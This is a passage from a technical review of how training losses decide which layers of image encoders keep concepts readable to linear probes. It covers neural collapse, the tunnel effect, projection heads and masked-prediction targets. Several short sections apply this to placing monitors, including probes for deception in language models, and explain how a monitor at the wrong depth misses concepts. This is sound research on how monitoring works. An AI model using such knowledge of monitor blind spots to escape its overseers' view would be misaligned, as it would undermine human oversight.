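| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 92.0 |
| Penalty on head weights | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
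| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Cosine softmax is 0.9 percentage points more accurate than softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points less accurate on Cars. Across the nine losses, average transfer accuracy tends to fall as class separation increases (rank correlation of −0.93).

The nine losses differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't show that tighter classes cause the worse transfer. Changing only the temperature of cosine softmax is a better test. Between τ = 0.04 and τ = 0.08, class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and Cars accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%.

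Pets was the exception, as slightly tighter classes made it slightly easier to classify. This fits the explanation, because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the output head and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, the softmax networks did worst and those with high class separation did much better. Tight classes help probes for concepts the network was trained to label and hurt probes for other concepts.

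### Differences confined to the last blocks

To find where the networks diverge, Kornblith and colleagues used *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares two layers by how they arrange the same n images. For each layer, they subtract the average activation and make an n × n table of the dot products between images. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, A and B:

CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / (√Σ A_ij² · √Σ B_ij²).

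Rotating all of a layer's activations or multiplying them by the same constant doesn't change the table's pattern, so CKA can compare networks that started from different random weights.

Corresponding layers were very similar for most of the network's depth, whatever the loss. Consistent differences appeared only from about block 13 of 16, a relative depth of 0.81, though the paper calls this the last third of the network. The share of non-zero values in the activations was also similar for all losses in the first three of the network's four stages, but in the final activation it was 92.8% for softmax and less than 25% for cosine softmax and squared error.

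However, CKA can miss a concept that accounts for little of the variation. Suppose one layer gives four photographs the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number encodes car or lorry and the second encodes day or night. If another layer keeps only the first number, the CKA between the two layers is 0.71. If day or night were encoded as ±0.1 instead of ±1, the CKA would be above 0.999, even though a linear probe could still read the time of day perfectly from the first layer and not at all from the second. Because the early blocks are similar across losses, most concepts are probably equally readable there under every loss, but only probes for those concepts could confirm this.

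### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme form of class separation in 2020 and named it *neural collapse*. It appears when training continues after a classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) lists four properties. The activations of each class converge to their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible, so any two of K class averages have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). The head's weight vectors align with the class averages. The network chooses the class whose average is nearest to the input's activations.

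Suppose a network learns to tell cars from lorries, and half the photographs of each were taken at night. After complete collapse, all cars have the same activation. Any probe, linear or not, then gives the same answer for every car, so it can't tell day from night with more than 50% accuracy. A probe can recover a concept only if the class determines it. In a fully collapsed network trained on ImageNet, for example, a linear probe could still tell animals from vehicles, because it can separate any group of collapsed classes from the rest.

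Real networks usually don't reach this point. A linear probe can still read a distinction that has shrunk to a thousandth of its former size if nothing else varies in that direction, because the probe can give it a very large weight. But noise can hide the distinction, and probe training often penalises large weights, as it did in the transfer tests. A concept that transfers poorly may therefore still be present but faint.

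The loss doesn't require the network to erase everything that varies within a class. ResNet-50's final activation has 2,048 numbers, more than 1,000 logits can use, so other information could remain without raising the loss. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why variation within a class tends to shrink anyway. It studies networks made only of linear layers, with weights about as small as the task allows and training inputs nearly perpendicular to each other. Under these assumptions, it proves that the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them shrinks by a roughly constant factor at every layer. If each layer cut this ratio to a third of its previous value, five layers would reduce it to 1/243 of where it started.

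In nonlinear networks, within-class spread can start to shrink in the early layers. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured every layer of three networks trained with squared error on five small image datasets. The spread shrank mostly in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept growing through the last layer. But training did not noticeably reduce the spread on CIFAR-100, the only dataset with 100 classes. The measurements used training images, so they don't show how far new images collapse.

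### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, looked for the depth at which a classifier has largely separated the classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and fitted linear probes for those classes at every layer. They also measured each layer's *numerical rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary appreciably.

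Probe accuracy nearly levelled off at around layer 5 of a plain network with 12 hidden layers, layer 8 of the 19-layer convolutional network VGG-19, and layer 19 of ResNet-34. The paper calls the layers after this point the *tunnel*. In the tunnels of the plain network and VGG-19, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. ResNet-34's rank was higher and less regular.

The researchers then probed the same networks for ten CIFAR-100 classes that were not in the networks' training data. In most cases, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy fell as the rank fell.

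Making the plain network deeper only lengthened the tunnel, which still began at about layer 4. A monitor moved between models at the same relative depth can therefore end up in the wrong place. Layer 4 is at a relative depth of 0.5 in an eight-layer network but 0.25 in a 16-layer one, so a probe kept at 0.5 would sit at layer 8 of the longer network, inside the tunnel.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer network with linear ones, the rank fell in a similar way, so linear layers can produce much the same compression. A linear layer turns an activation h into Ah, and a probe with weights w after it gives the same scores as a probe with weights Aᵀw before it. The best possible linear probe after such a layer therefore can't be better than the best one before it, though it can be worse. As far as a real tunnel behaves like a stack of linear layers, a monitor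 placed inside it can't do better than one placed just before it.

### More classes, larger images and transformers

These experiments used small images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes to test whether the tunnel persists under other conditions. For each new dataset, they divided probe accuracy at the last layer before the head by accuracy at the best layer. A ratio of 100% means there is no tunnel.

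Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their best accuracy on average across the new datasets, and only four retained 95% or more. Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 raised average retention from 36% to 73%. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised it from 64% to 78%, and higher resolution also helped. Increasing the number of layers from 11 to 17 lowered it from 89% to 69%. The paper concludes that the tunnel shrinks, and can disappear, as training data become more varied.

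Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had much weaker tunnels, with one exception.

| Network trained on ImageNet labels | Accuracy retained, average of eight datasets | Accuracy retained, aircraft models |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (transformer) | 96% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt-B (newer convolutional network) | 96% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 37% |

The exception is the architecture that Kornblith and colleagues used, so the size of their effect may not carry over to transformers. Even in the transformer, the drop is larger than average for fine distinctions such as the model of an aircraft.

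Skean and colleagues' probes for ImageNet classes had suggested that image transformers need next-patch training to show a mid-depth peak, and two newer studies tested this. *Layer by layer, module by module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) probed a label-trained transformer on 11 other datasets. Probes worked better on middle layers than on the last layer when the images differed strongly from the training data, such as noisy ones. After the transformer was trained further on the probed dataset, the last layer was best again. A mid-depth peak therefore doesn't require next-patch training. The paper attributes the peak to the change in the data, but further training also turned the probed classes into training labels, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

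*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 18 datasets and 15 image transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. The last layer was the best more often than any other, but the best layer moved earlier as the test images became more corrupted.

They also compared different vectors within a layer. Probes were more accurate on the hidden activation inside the last feed-forward step than on the residual stream in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. In a label-trained transformer with 307 million parameters, using the hidden activation raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 68.3%. Choosing the best layer and vector for each dataset raised it to 70.4%, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers made the choice using test results. The hidden activation is also longer than the residual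 stream, typically by a factor of four, which gives the probe more numbers to work with. Still, a gain of at most 4.4 points suggests that large transformers lose much less in their last layers than the small networks did.

### Choosing a layer for a concept that isn't a label

Monitoring a concept the network was never trained to label is safest in the layers before compression begins. In these image classifiers, compression begins anywhere from less than halfway through a network trained on ten classes to the very end of one trained on varied data.

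The same reasoning might apply to deception in language models, because deception is rarely a training label, but none of these experiments tested language. Next-token training has tens of thousands of possible targets and very varied inputs, conditions that weakened the tunnel in image models. Neural collapse is also strongest when a network reaches zero training error, which language models rarely do. A language model retrained to sort requests into only "safe" and "unsafe" would be closer to the CIFAR-10 networks, and its last layers might lose distinctions between kinds of unsafe request.

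The best layer also depends on the monitor's job. In their 2025 study, Harun and colleagues added two layers, designed to collapse, between a network's encoder and its output head, and compared activations before and after them. In VGG17, linear probes for new classes had an error of 42% before the added layers and 66% after them. The later activations were better for flagging images unlike the training data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network wrongly accepted 88% of unfamiliar ones using the earlier activations and 65% using the later ones. An engineer who wants to both recognise a concept and detect unfamiliar inputs may therefore need to read two layers.

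Accuracy on the training labels is a poor guide to where compression begins. Masarczyk and colleagues placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe for those labels reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 17-layer network that Harun and colleagues trained for their 2024 study, this rule gives layer 14, but accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9. An engineer would do better to probe every layer for the concept the monitor has to detect. If labelled examples are scarce, the engineer could probe for a similar concept that also wasn't a training label.

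## Contrastive encoders and the layers that serve only the loss

Image classifiers tend to lose distinctions within a class in their last layers. Contrastive training has a similar effect, even though it uses no class labels. The network learns to recognise when two altered pictures come from the same photograph, and the layers nearest the loss become so specialised in this task that researchers usually discard them after training.

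### The loss and the information it penalises

The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It takes a batch of N photographs and makes two altered copies, or *views*, of each one by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. An encoder, normally a ResNet-50, turns each view into an activation h of 2,048 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer, the *projection head*, turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers. For two views i and j of the same photograph, the loss is

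ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ)],

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch. This is softmax cross-entropy again, except that the options are now the other views, and the right answer is the one from the same photograph.

Suppose a batch contains one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and colour distortion gives each a warm view and a cool view. Let the first number in z be 1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, and let the second be 1 for a warm view and −1 for a cool one. The warm cat is then (1, 1) and the cool cat is (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. The warm dog, (−1, 1), also has a cosine of 0 with the warm cat, so it matches the warm cat as well as the cool cat does, although the cool cat is the correct match. With τ = 0.5, the loss for the warm cat is 0.76. If z contained only the first number, the warm cat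 would have a cosine of 1 with the cool cat and −1 with both dogs, and its loss would fall to 0.04.

Without a projection head, the encoder has to drop the colour to reach the lower loss. With a head, it can keep both numbers in h while the head multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0. A linear probe on h then recovers the colour perfectly, but a probe on z performs at chance.

The choice of alterations therefore determines which information the loss penalises. With cropping alone, two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, and a network can match them by colour without recognising any objects. Chen and colleagues added colour distortion to prevent this. As they increased its strength from an eighth of the normal setting to the full setting, linear probe accuracy on the ImageNet classes rose from 59.6% to 63.2%.

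### Before and after the projection head

In SimCLR, training with a projection head improves the layer before the head, h, but the head's own output, z, is a poor place for a probe. Linear probes for the ImageNet classes were more than 10 percentage points more accurate on h than on z. Training with a nonlinear head also made probes on h more than 10 points more accurate than training with no head, and about 3 points more accurate than training with a linear head.

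To find out what the head removes, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify which alteration was applied to a view. For this test they added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the usual alterations during training. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| What to identify | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
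| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Clean or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Here h and z had the same length, so the head didn't lose the information just by shortening the vector. The classifiers also had hidden layers, so the rotation is less likely to have survived in a nonlinear form. Oddly, greyscale remained almost perfectly readable after the head, although the loss should penalise it as it penalises rotation.

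Like a language model's output layer, a linear head can discard part of its input. With 128 outputs, it discards at least 1,920 of the 2,048 directions in h. In *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022) split h into the part a linear head uses and the part it discards. On three small image datasets, linear classifiers did better on the discarded part than on the head's output. On ImageNet, they did worse on the discarded part than on the head's output, though still far better than chance.

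*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) extends the idea to nonlinear heads, which can ignore different directions for different images. If the alterations move an image's activation along a curve, a nonlinear head can squeeze the whole curve towards one point, while a linear head can only flatten the same directions everywhere. The theorem for nonlinear heads proves that a suitable head exists, but not that training will find it.

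These results show how h can retain a concept that the loss penalises in z. They don't show which concepts h will retain, or how far before the loss a probe has to be placed.

### Mismatch between the training task and the probe

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) treat removing the head as a new case of an existing practice in transfer learning, where researchers often cut off a network's last layers before using it for another task. They argue that the last layers fit the training task, so cutting them off helps when the probe's task is different. If so, the best layer should depend on what the probe is meant to detect, and the advantage of earlier layers should disappear when the two tasks match.

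They tested the first prediction with computer-generated scenes in which they controlled an object's rotation, the floor's colour, and a spotlight's colour and position. In a network trained with labels to predict rotation, probes for rotation did best at the last layer, but probes for the spotlight's position did best three to five layers earlier. With SimCLR training, all these properties were easiest to read before the head. Probes for rotation did best at the encoder's fourth block, and probes for the spotlight's colour did best at the third.

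The best layer to probe can depend on the task and the amount of labelled data, and it is sometimes inside the head. In a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, probes for the ImageNet classes did best on the encoder's output. With only 1% of the labelled examples, they did best on the output of the head's first layer, as did probes for land use in satellite images.

For the second prediction, Bordes and colleagues changed only which images counted as matching pairs in the SimCLR loss. With the usual pairs, ImageNet probe accuracy was around 30 points lower at the end of the head than at the encoder. When the pairs were different photographs of the same class, accuracy was much higher at the end of the head. When the pairs were nearest neighbours according to another network, which needs no labels, the gap shrank on several datasets. This is strong evidence for the mismatch explanation, because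 the loss formula and the architecture stayed the same.

One of their results shows that the training task alone can't fully predict the best layer. They trained two networks on the same labels with different optimisers. Probe accuracy was nearly the same at every measured layer in the network that overfitted, but varied widely across layers in the other.

### Unequal weights that grow with depth

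*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation. It treats an input as a list of independent features, where feature i has strength φ_i. An alteration randomizes the sign of feature i with probability α_i and adds noise of variance σ² to every feature. The network has two linear layers, and the second is the projection head.

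Training tends to balance the two layers, so that each contributes the square root of the total weight on a feature. If the network has room for all the features, feature i has weight γ_i before the head and γ_i² after it, where

γ_i² = (1 − α_i)φ_i / (φ_i² + σ²).

Suppose two features have strength 1 and no noise, and the alterations never touch the first but randomise the second three quarters of the time. Their weights are 1 and 0.5 before the head and 1 and 0.25 after it, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to 4. Very strong features also get small weights. A feature of strength 4 that the alterations never touch has the same weights as the second feature, 0.5 before the head and 0.25 after it.

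A linear probe can undo unequal weights as long as none of them is zero, so in the linear network the advantage of probing before the head is that the probe needs fewer labelled examples. Xue and colleagues prove that with nonlinear layers, from suitable initial weights, a feature that the alterations destroy completely can vanish after the head and still have a non-zero weight before it.

The theory predicts that a probe will do better on the layer before the head if the alterations disrupt the concept it looks for, or if that concept is very weak or very strong in the training images. Xue and colleagues tested this by pasting handwritten digits onto small photographs, training ResNet-18 networks on them with the SimCLR loss, and probing for the digits. The more often one view of a pair lacked its digit, the larger the advantage of the layer before the head. As the digits became more visible,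 accuracy after the head rose and then fell, while accuracy before it barely changed. Strong weight decay, which shrinks weights that the loss doesn't need, removed the advantage and sometimes reversed it.

They also replaced the trained head with a fixed one, which divides the second number in h by a constant, the third by the constant squared and so on. The table compares probes on networks trained without a head to probes on the layer before each kind of head.

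| Accuracy (%) | No head | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits pasted on photographs | 77.0 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| 100 fine classes, contrastive training on 20 coarse labels | 21.8 | 36.0 | 30.2 |
| 100 fine classes, ordinary training on 20 coarse labels | 31.4 | 33.7 | 32.2 |
| Cars in unfamiliar surroundings | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.0 |

The fixed head matched or beat the trained one in two of the four tests and gave part of the benefit in the others, so unequal weighting explains much of the effect but perhaps not all. The two middle rows also show that a head can partly protect an encoder from losing detail within classes through neural collapse. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* notes that researchers have extended projection heads to supervised learning.

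The two explanations differ when the probe's task is the same as the training task. If the mismatch explanation is right, the last layer should be best in that case, as it was on ImageNet. But Xue and colleagues found that after contrastive training on the 20 coarse labels, probes for those labels did slightly better before the head than after it (55.2% against 53.6%). Their theory allows for this, because a feature that is very strong in the training data gets a small weight. With ordinary supervised training, probes did almost equally well at the two layers.

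### An encoder whose last layers became the head

If researchers leave out the projection head, the loss acts directly on the encoder's last layer, the one a user would normally probe. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) found that the number of directions in which activations vary shrinks mostly in whichever layer the loss acts on. Without a head, the encoder's last layer therefore takes over the head's role and loses some of these directions. The paper's mathematical analysis covers only linear layers at the end of the network, but the measurements come from ordinary convolutional networks.

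In a large transformer, this can affect many layers. Perception Encoder is a family of image and video encoders from Meta that learn to match pictures with their captions. The loss works as in SimCLR, but the second member of each pair is a caption encoded by a text encoder. The largest version has 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters. A single attention block combines the activations from all parts of the image into one vector, and there is no multi-layer projection head to discard.

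In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared every layer of their model with the layers of AIMv2, which learned to generate captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They froze the networks and tested each layer on classification, answering questions about images through a language model, and spatial tasks such as detecting objects and estimating distance.

AIMv2 did well on question answering and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, as their training would suggest. On tasks further from their training, both often performed best in their middle layers and worse in later ones, as DINOv2 did on reading text in images. The middle layers of Perception Encoder matched or nearly matched AIMv2 on language tasks and DINOv2 on spatial tasks, but in almost every case performance fell quickly towards the output.

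The next table gives results for three spatial tasks, with the best layer in brackets. Tracking means following an object through a video, and segmentation means labelling every part of an image. Higher scores are better for both. Depth is measured by the error in estimated distance, so lower is better.

| Model | Layers | Tracking: best, last | Segmentation: best, last | Depth error: best, last |
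|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMv2-3B | 24 | 54.7 (13), 29.3 | 41.6 (20), 31.9 | 0.311 (16), 0.326 |
| DINOv2-g | 40 | 58.5 (40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37), 48.4 | 0.279 (27), 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder | 50 | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |
| The same after spatial alignment | 50 | 61.5 (50), 61.5 | 49.3 (49), 48.9 | 0.262 (46), 0.275 |

Only the segmentation scores come from linear probes. The tracking scores come from comparing activations directly, and the depth scores come from a larger decoder, so the columns differ in readout method as well as in concept.

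Bolya and colleagues found a likely cause of the decline in tracking performance. Up to layer 32, each part of the image attends mainly to its surroundings. From layer 33, a few background positions become *global tokens*, which every other position attends to and which gather information about the whole image. Tracking requires matching each part of one frame to the corresponding part of the next, and performance peaks at layer 32. Tasks that depend more on recognising objects peak later, so they seem to benefit from the global information. The paper describes layers 33 to 50 as an 18-layer decoder for this information.

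### Attention pooling and the shape of the depth curve

To find out how the middle layers became so useful, Bolya and colleagues studied a smaller model, the 24-layer L/14. They started with the standard training recipe for CLIP, a contrastive model of images and text, and added changes one at a time while keeping the data and the amount of compute fixed. After each change, they tested every second layer on object detection.

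Together, the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, increasing the image resolution in stages during training. Bolya and colleagues infer that building the single vector for the loss takes several layers, about six in the final L/14 model, or the last quarter of the network. This estimate comes from one task and could differ for another. In the 50-layer model, for example, the best layer ranges from 32 for tracking to 47 for questions about images.

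One of the changes was *attention pooling*. The original model collected information about the whole image in a special token that passed through all the layers, and the loss used that token's final activation. With attention pooling, an extra transformer block after the last layer attends to all positions and produces the vector for the loss. Most of the other changes only raised or lowered the depth curve, but attention pooling changed its shape and moved the best layer closer to the output. A plausible reason is that the extra block took over some of the processing that the last layers had been doing.

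This test provides some of the most direct evidence that an output head can move a concept, since the data, loss and compute budget stayed the same. However, the researchers added attention pooling on top of several earlier changes, so its effect might be different in the original recipe, and they measured it for only one kind of task.

Two other changes, larger batches and a different optimiser with a higher learning rate, helped the model fit its loss but did not improve detection at the best layer. Similarly, in SimCLR, the setting that was most accurate at matching views got 92.1% of the matches right but gave only 57.0% accuracy on the ImageNet classes, while another setting got 87.8% of the matches right and gave 64.4%. A lower training loss therefore does not guarantee that other concepts have become easier to read.

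### Alignment tuning

Users normally take an encoder's last layer, so Bolya and colleagues trained the model further to bring the useful features there, which they call *alignment tuning*. In the language version, they removed the last three layers of the 50-layer model and connected layer 47 to the language model Llama 3.2 3B through a small network. They then trained the encoder, the small network and Llama together to predict the next token of answers and captions for 70 million images, documents and videos.

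Layer 47, the best layer for questions about images before this training, was also the best place to connect the language model. In a shorter trial, the average score was 76.9 with layer 41, 78.1 with layer 47 and 75.9 with layer 50. Most of the difference between layers 47 and 50 came from questions about text and charts, where layer 47 scored 65.9 and layer 50 scored 56.6. So further training did not fully make up for starting from a layer that had lost some of this information.

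After alignment, the last remaining layer worked best for every category of task, including grounding, which means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. Alignment used no grounding data, so Bolya and colleagues conclude that it moved an existing ability from the middle layers to the last one.

The spatial version doesn't use a language model. Its last layer learns to reproduce the original model's layer 41. Training hides much of the image and randomly skips parts of the network so that this task isn't trivial. This alone improved detection, segmentation and depth, but tracking remained weak. The researchers therefore added a second target from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The encoder had to learn how similar each pair of positions in an image was according to SAM's outlines. On its own, this target improved tracking but made the other results worse. With both targets,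 the last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5, and the best layer for tracking moved from 32 to 50.

Further training can move a concept by 18 layers without any change to the network's architecture. An engineer who kept a probe at layer 32 after such training would be reading the wrong layer, even if the concept had become easier to read.

### Sex and age in a model that identifies gorillas

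All the networks so far either lost or displaced concepts that their loss didn't need. Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, studied a model that kept two such concepts almost to the end. They took DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, and trained it further to recognise individual western lowland gorillas in photographs from the wild. The model has no classification head. Its final activation passes through a projection to 256 numbers, and the loss compares three photographs at a time:

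L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Here a and p show the same gorilla, n shows a different one, d is the distance between two vectors and m is a margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the distances are 0.4 to the same gorilla and 0.5 to the other, the loss is 0.1. With the first distance still at 0.4, the loss is zero once the second is at least 0.6. The formula does not include the gorillas' sex or age.

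Even so, linear probes on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas that neither the model nor the probes had seen. Both were easier to read in the later layers. A probe trained on only one photograph of each of 46 adults could still read sex. The unseen gorillas included only 21 adults, so the exact figure for sex is less certain than the thousands of test photographs might suggest.

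The original DINOv3 did about as well, so the concepts were already there before training on gorillas, which changed how the network encoded them. The cosine similarity between the sex probe's directions in the original and retrained models fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Each model's probes still worked well on the other model in most layers but got worse near the output. Retraining had therefore kept the concept in the last layers but changed its direction, so a monitor there would need refitting.

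To test whether the model uses the sex direction, Nolting and colleagues added it to the activations at layer 9, ran the remaining layers, and checked which other gorilla the altered photograph most resembled. The match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex in 24% of cases, compared with fewer than 4% for random directions of the same length. Less than 1% of the altered photographs ended up unusually far from all normal ones, so the intervention hadn't simply scrambled the activations.

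The same test was much less convincing for age, although the age probe was almost as accurate. The answers changed only at strengths that also pushed many photographs outside the normal range.

The sex probe may also rely partly on a shortcut. In photographs of females nursing an infant, the regions that influenced its answer often included the infant. The researchers found a similar risk with polar bears. Two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could learn to recognise the enclosure instead of the animal's sex.

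### How well closeness to the objective predicts depth

Bolya and colleagues observe that features decline less towards the output for tasks closer to the training objective. In the 50-layer Perception Encoder, the best layer is three from the end for questions about images, six for segmentation, 11 for depth and 18 for tracking, which is roughly the order in which one would expect captions to help. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in SigLIP 2, another encoder that learns partly by matching images with text. From layer 0 to layer 26, accuracy on the ImageNet classes rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of reconstructions of the original pixels fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, about a sevenfold increase in squared error.

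Nobody has an independent measure of how close a concept is to the objective, so it is easy to decide after seeing the results that a concept must have been far away. Closeness also fails to predict how readable a concept is at its best layer. Captions rarely mention distances, but Perception Encoder had the lowest depth error of the three models at layer 39. It is therefore too strong to say that a concept survives in proportion to its closeness to the objective.

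SigLIP 2 provides a partial test, because its training adds captioning and spatial losses to the contrastive loss of the original SigLIP. Bolya and colleagues found that the original's tracking score fell from 48.7 at its best layer to 36.3 at its last, while the score of a similarly sized SigLIP 2 model fell only from 51.4 to 45.3. The best layer was still near the middle of the network, at layer 15 of 27, compared with layer 16 in the original. The extra losses may have helped the last layer keep spatial information, but the two models also used different image resolutions.

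The distance between a layer and the loss matters too. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a 12-layer encoder trained with a caption-matching loss and an image-generation loss. Moving the caption-matching loss from layer 6 to layer 12 raised the accuracy of linear probes on the last layer from 66.6% to 72.5%. The researchers did not probe the layers in between, so the classes may have been just as readable at layer 6 when the loss was there.

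For contrastive models, it is more useful to ask whether the concept differs between the two members of a matching pair. Rotation differed between two views of a photograph, and the SimCLR head removed it. A gorilla's sex is the same in every photograph of that gorilla and helps distinguish it from others, so keeping that information helps reduce the loss even though sex was never a label. The greyscale result shows that this criterion can fail, but an engineer can apply it before running any probes.

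None of these experiments involved deception or other safety concepts. If a text encoder were trained to match passages on the same topic, an honest and a deceptive passage about one topic could form a matching pair. The loss would then penalise any difference between them in the final vector, and a probe for deception would probably do better several layers earlier. If the matching passages always came from the same speaker in the same conversation, they would usually be both honest or both deceptive, and the final vector would be more likely to preserve the distinction.

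## Predicting pixels, embeddings or hidden layers

Masked image training hides part of a picture and trains a network to predict the hidden part from the rest. The target can be the missing pixels, or the activations that a second network computes for them at some depth. Researchers can therefore move the target from the second network's input to its output and change little else, which is the closest they have to direct control over where concepts sit. Most of the measurements concern the ImageNet object classes.

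### Three kinds of target

The networks in these experiments are image transformers, which pass one activation per patch through a stack of layers called blocks. ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base) have 12 blocks, and ViT-L (large) has 24.

MAE, the masked autoencoder introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), hides about 75% of an image's patches and gives its encoder only the visible ones. A much smaller decoder then receives the encoder's final activations, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. CrossMAE is a variant in which the placeholders attend to the encoder's activations but not to each other.

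I-JEPA, from *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), predicts embeddings instead of pixels. It keeps two copies of the encoder. The *student* receives the visible patches and learns by gradient descent. The *teacher* receives the whole picture, and its final activations at the hidden patches are the targets. After each step, the teacher's weights θ_T move slightly towards the student's weights θ_S:

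θ_T ← m·θ_T + (1 − m)·θ_S.

With m = 0.99, the teacher closes 1% of the gap at each step.

Because the network in this design makes its own targets, both copies could learn to give the same activation for every picture. The prediction would then be perfect, but the activations would contain no information. This failure is called *collapse*. It can't happen in the same way with pixel targets, because training can't change them. *Rethinking JEPA* also keeps the student's targets fixed. It trains a teacher to predict pixels, freezes it, and then trains a student to predict the teacher's activations.

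The third option is to predict the teacher's hidden layers. The data2vec models average the teacher's last several layers into one target. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bootleg, which keeps the layers separate.

### One training step of Bootleg

In the small model, where each activation has 384 numbers, a training step goes as follows:

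1. Bootleg cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches and hides four rectangles, which may overlap. On average, the student receives about 29% of the patches.
2. The teacher processes the whole picture. At each hidden patch, Bootleg takes the outputs of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, subtracts each output's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It joins the four results into one target of 1,536 numbers.
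3. The student processes the visible patches along with a few extra tokens. One of these, the *class token*, can collect information about the whole picture.
4. For each rectangle, a small transformer called the predictor receives the student's final activations and a placeholder for each hidden patch. It outputs 1,536 numbers per hidden patch.
5. The loss is the mean squared error between these numbers and the targets. Its gradient updates the student and the predictor, and then the teacher moves towards the student.

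The predictor reads only the student's last layer, so that layer must contain the information needed to predict both the teacher's early activations, which mostly encode edges and textures, and its late ones. Early-exit losses in language models instead attach the output head to inner layers.

Joining the four outputs preserves information that averaging would lose. Two blocks with standardised outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to (0, 0), and so do two blocks with the signs reversed. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the outputs of blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12, the accuracy of a linear probe on the student's output fell from 67.8% to 57.2%.

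### Moving the target through the network

Lowe and colleagues first trained small I-JEPA models, each to predict one block of the teacher, and scored the finished encoders with an attention probe. The best single target was block 2. Accuracy fell for deeper targets and rose again for the final layer. In the base model, the best target was block 6.

They then trained models to predict a hidden block and the final layer together. In the small model, block 6 was the worst single target but the best one to combine with the final layer. They suggest that a middle layer alone is too far from the pixels to keep training grounded and not abstract enough for the model to learn object classes. When the final layer supplies the abstraction, the middle layer can add the information that the final layer lacks most.

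The next table compares larger sets of targets in the small model. Both columns give linear probe scores on the finished encoder's output, and higher is better.

| Target | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 52.9 | 17.7 |
| Block 12 | 56.7 | 18.8 |
| Pixels and block 12 | 59.0 | 21.7 |
| Blocks 1 to 4 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
| Blocks 5 to 8 | 61.6 | 23.0 |
| Blocks 9 to 12 | 60.2 | 19.7 |
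| Blocks 3 to 12 | 64.6 | 24.5 |
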